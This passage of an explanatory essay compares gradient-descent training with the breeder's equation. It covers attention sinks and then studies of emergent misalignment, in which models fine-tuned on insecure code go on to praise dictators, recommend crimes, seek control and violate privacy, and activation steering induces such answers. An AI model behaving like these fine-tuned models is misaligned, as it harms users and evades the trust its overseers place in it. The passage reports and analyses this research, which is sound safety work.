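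The benefit of heads switching off is less settled. Barbero and colleagues found almost no sinks in small models trained on passages of 128 tokens, and many in models trained on longer ones, as the mixing idea predicts. Sun and colleagues found that maximum passage length had little effect in their much larger models. Sinks became rare only when the researchers stopped training the models to predict words near the start of a passage, and they concluded that sinks help heads ignore distant words. Running both tests on models of the same size would show whether the findings conflict.

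The term "attention sink" may cover more than one trait. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) reports two kinds in networks that process images. Some sinks have values near zero and switch heads off, while others have ordinary values and spread shared information to the whole image. Adding gates removed the first kind and produced more of the second. Anyone who had asked what "the sink" is for would have wrongly assumed that it had a single function.

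### Emergent misalignment as a correlated response

Training can also change behaviour that nobody meant to change. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a well-behaved language model, training it further on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. It gave answers like these 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6 per cent of the time on a broader set of 48.

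It resembles the correlated responses that the breeder's equation describes, in which selection on body size also enlarges the brain. Gradient descent has a similar equation. Suppose that fine-tuning reduces a loss *L*, and that *B* is the probability of a harmful answer to some unrelated question. For a small step with learning rate *η*,

*change in B ≈ −η × (sum over all weights of slope of L × slope of B)*

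The sum plays the role that genetic covariance plays in breeding. Suppose a network has two weights, the learning rate is 0.1, and the slopes of *L* are −0.5 and −0.4. The weights then rise by 0.05 and 0.04. If the slopes of *B* are 0 and 0.3, the probability of a harmful answer rises by 0.012, even though no training example concerned that question. If the slopes of *B* were instead 0.4 and −0.5, the effects of the two weight changes would cancel.

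*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) measured a version of this sum in a model with 14 billion weights. The first step of training on insecure code favoured misaligned answers more than the first step on the same code presented as teaching material. But the difference was only about 7 per cent of their shared effect, and a step on harmless conversation pointed more strongly in the same direction. So the link exists before fine-tuning, but at the first step it is hardly specific to bad examples.

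Nadaf's other experiments are stronger. He had the original model read identical replies, once as the words of a reckless speaker and once as those of a careful one, and recorded how its internal activity differed. The differences were similar across four unrelated subjects. When he blocked that pattern of activity throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size changed nothing. Adding the pattern to the original model made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned without any fine-tuning.

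This suggests that the model already represents what kind of speaker it is imitating, and that bad examples in one subject shift that representation in every subject. However, blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour. This shows that the two are linked but not that one is a by-product of the other, just as stopping bodies from growing would also stop brains from growing without showing that either is a by-product.

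Separately fine-tuned models share some internal mechanisms, as expected if their misalignment has a common cause. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked attention heads by their connection with misalignment and found that three of the top five were the same in every model. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice tend to give harmful recommendations. A single switch from good to bad would not produce that difference, though a set of correlations between behaviours could, because a model's response to training would then depend on which behaviour the training favoured.

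*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that narrow fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier safety training. The biological parallel would be closer to the loss of egg markings on islands without parasites than to a correlated response. If all fine-tuning did this equally, insecure code presented as teaching material should do as much harm as ordinary insecure code. Betley and colleagues found that it did much less. In Nadaf's model, though, it did at least as much, with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent misaligned answers against 1.8 to 5.2 per cent for ordinary insecure code, so erosion remains possible there.

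Some of the reported effects may come from the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that seemed to recover from misalignment after only a few good examples. Much of this apparent recovery depended on the length of the responses in the training data. Once the researchers had evened out the lengths, they could push the models into misalignment and back repeatedly.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to break a correlation, much as the butterfly breeders had. They varied the course of fine-tuning in search of a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example. Like ten generations of selection on eyespot colour, this shows that the two are hard to separate by the methods they tried, not that separating them is impossible.

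The breeder's equation describes inherited differences among many animals, while the sum over weights describes a single network and can change after every training step. A breeder who has measured the covariances can predict how each trait will respond for at least a few generations. Zhang and colleagues found a rough equivalent in networks. Misalignment varied across questions, and a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning helped predict how badly it would answer afterwards.
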